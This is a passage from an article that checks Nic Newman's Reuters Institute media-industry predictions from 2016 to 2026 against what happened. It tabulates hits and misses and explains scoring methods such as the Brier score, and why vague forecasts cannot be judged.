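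| 2016 | Yahoo shrinks, breaks up or finds a buyer | Verizon agreed in July to buy its main business | Hit |
| 2023 | Musk steps down as Twitter's chief executive | Linda Yaccarino replaced him in June | Hit |
| 2023 | Apple enters the headset market | Apple announced a headset in June but sold none until February 2024 | Partly right |
| 2023 | Support for third-party cookies ends | Browsers such as Google's Chrome still allowed them | Miss |
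| 2024 | AI-written search answers begin to roll out widely | Google launched AI Overviews in the US in May | Hit |
| 2024 | X, Meta and TikTok offer more paid or privacy-friendly options | X and Meta did, but TikTok launched no widely available ad-free version | Partly right |
| 2024 | Google phases out third-party cookies | Google dropped the plan in July | Miss |
| 2025 | Siri and Alexa get AI upgrades | Amazon began to release the new Alexa, but Apple postponed the main changes to Siri | Partly right |
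| 2025 | Donald Trump restricts mainstream journalists' access | The White House barred the Associated Press from some events in February | Hit |
| 2025 | The US government cuts funding for public broadcasters | Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion in July | Hit |

The 2016 edition's predictions did badly, with one right and four wrong. Those in the later editions did much better, with four right, three partly right and two wrong.

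Both of the later misses came from expecting Google's Chrome browser to stop supporting third-party cookies soon. These are small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. Google had said it would make the change, and Newman called the end of these cookies "imminent" in both January 2023 and January 2024. Many people in publishing believed this, and some publishers changed their business plans because of it. But Google had already postponed the change more than once, which was a reason for doubt.

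The contrast between 2016 and the later editions partly reflects how hard the predictions were. Few companies change hands in any given year. If each of the five on the 2016 list had a 5% chance of being sold, Newman could expect only a quarter of a hit:

5 × 0.05 = 0.25

One hit out of five would then be better than chance. However, the hit was easy to predict, because Yahoo had already announced in December 2015 that it planned to separate its main business from its stake in the Chinese company Alibaba. Newman also introduced the list with "We could see any of the following", so he wasn't saying that each deal was likely.

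The prediction that Musk would resign was easy too, mostly because he had already promised to. In December 2022, after losing a poll of Twitter users, he said he would resign as soon as he found a successor. The Reuters Institute published the prediction the following month. In the 2024 edition, Newman points out that he "correctly predicted" the resignation.

Newman could show how confident he is by attaching probabilities to his predictions. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't:

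(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25 and tells readers nothing about which events are more likely. Words such as "likely", "expect" and "could" can't be scored this way, because nobody knows what probability Newman means by them.

In the 2025 edition, Nic Newman and Federica Cherubini expected the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to be settled or "kicked further down the track". The case was still going at the end of the year, so they were right. But the prediction was worded so broadly that only a final ruling within the year could have proved it wrong, and large copyright cases rarely end that quickly.

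### AI agents and low-quality AI content

The 2025 edition also makes broader predictions about AI that the scoring rule leaves out. Newman and Cherubini thought AI agents were likely to be one of the year's most intriguing developments. Technology companies did release agents in 2025, including one that OpenAI launched in January that could use a web browser.

Agents were slower to affect everyday life. A year later, Newman wrote that he had predicted their emergence and that readers could now "expect to start to see real-world impact" in 2026. Of the executives asked about conversational interfaces, a related technology that lets people talk to their devices, 51% had expected a "slow burn" and only 20% the next big thing.

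Newman and Cherubini also predicted a surge of realistic AI-made content and wider use of the phrase "AI slop" for low-quality examples. The phrase did spread, and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025. By the time of the 2026 edition, TikTok had disclosed that it hosted more than a billion AI-made videos. AI-made content did increase as predicted, but "surge" is too vague to score because almost any increase would fit.

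Other vague predictions look worse in hindsight. In the 2023 edition, Newman expected "a correction in the creator economy". Three years later he expected the creator economy to "continue to surge". Some creators did struggle in between, as he had warned, but he never said what would count as a correction. Leaving vague predictions out of the score therefore removes some probable misses as well as probable hits.

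When the editions give numbers for AI content, Newman has usually taken them from someone else. In January 2024 he cited a forecast that the vast majority of online content would be synthetic by 2026. The 2026 edition cites an estimate of 57%, which isn't a vast majority even if it's right. The estimate also includes text that AI had only translated, so people may have originally written much of it.

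### The 2026 edition's predictions about events

Newman's predictions for 2026 are harder to score than those in the earlier sample, because most of them have no clear threshold.

| Prediction for 2026 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sitting national leader hosts a podcast or YouTube show | Depends on what counts as a new podcast | Too vague to judge |
| The stock valuations of AI companies fall sharply | Newman names no companies, index or size of fall | Too vague to judge |
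| More media companies merge or buy each other | Buyers agreed to take over both halves of Vox Media | Hit |
| More countries restrict social media for under-16s | French MPs voted for a ban on under-15s, and Spain's prime minister proposed one for under-16s | Partly right |
| Content provenance labels become more widely used | Newman sets no target | Too vague to judge |

The podcast prediction is less precise than it sounds because it depends on what counts as a podcast. Newman based it on politicians such as Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who started a podcast in February 2025, and Zack Polanski, the leader of the Green Party in England and Wales, neither of whom leads a country. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has presented a monthly radio programme since 2014 that is also available as a podcast. If that counts, a national leader was already doing this long before 2026.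 Otherwise, Newman would need to explain how a podcast differs from a recorded radio address.

He put the prediction about AI valuations as a question, asking whether 2026 could be the year they "come down to earth with a bump". If AI shares fell by 25% in the spring and recovered by December, readers could disagree about whether that counted as a bump, since investors would have lost nothing over the year. The prediction would be testable if it specified a group of companies and, for example, that their combined value would be at least 20% lower on 31 December than on 1 January.

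The merger prediction was correct but easy to make, because media companies buy each other every year. Newman had called 2016 "another big year" for mergers and acquisitions, and in the 2023 edition he expected "a spate" of them. He also said that companies need to be larger to compete with technology platforms. The sale of Vox Media only partly supports that reason, because the deals made Penske Media larger but also split Vox Media in two.

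Newman expected other countries to follow Australia, whose social media ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025. One chamber of the French parliament voted for a ban in January 2026, and Spain proposed one in February. Both support his view of where governments were heading, but neither is a ban in force, so neither is enough to count his prediction as correct. In the 2025 edition, published soon after Australia passed its law, he and Cherubini had also predicted more laws of this kind.

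Provenance labels show where a photo or video came from and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA, named after the group of companies and news organisations behind it. In the 2025 edition, Newman and Cherubini wrote that its adoption was likely to be crucial. A year later, fewer than 1% of news images and videos published worldwide carried the information, and Newman called progress "painfully slow". His prediction of "wider use" in 2026 can be tested against that baseline, but a rise from 1% to 2% would fulfil it and still leave 98% of images without a label. Predicting a specific share, such as 5%, would have been more precise.

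### Direction, timing and size

Newman is best at predicting the direction of change. Seven of the nine predictions from 2023 to 2025 were at least partly right, and the less precise ones about AI search and AI-made content also got the direction right. Nine is a small sample, and several of these predictions extended an existing trend or repeated an announced plan. They can still be useful to a busy editor, who may not have noticed either.

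His timing is less reliable, and he is more often early than late. Apple's headset went on sale a year later than he expected. In the 2016 edition he expected Samsung to launch a phone that folds like a book within the year, but Samsung did not sell one until 2019. Technology companies tend to announce products before they are ready, so a forecaster who follows their announcements will often be too early. A publisher that spent money in 2023 to prepare for the end of cookies would have been preparing for a change that never happened.

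A list of predictions also leaves out what the forecaster didn't foresee. Newman expected 2022 to be "a year of careful consolidation" for news organisations, but Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and the economic effects upset many of their plans. He acknowledged a year later that few people had foreseen the invasion. A media analyst can't fairly be blamed for missing it, but the war affected publishers' finances that year more than most of the things he did predict.

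The past predictions give almost no evidence of how well Newman or the executives predict the size of a change. None of the 14 scored predictions contains a quantity. The Apple Watch forecast did, but it was too high. The 43% forecast for search traffic is unusual for the series because it has both a number and an approximate deadline, the end of 2028, and it will test the executives' judgement more than Newman's.

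To score the 43% forecast fairly, the institute would have to decide in advance which sites to measure and how much error to allow. If it allowed ten percentage points either way, any fall between 33% and 53% would count as correct.
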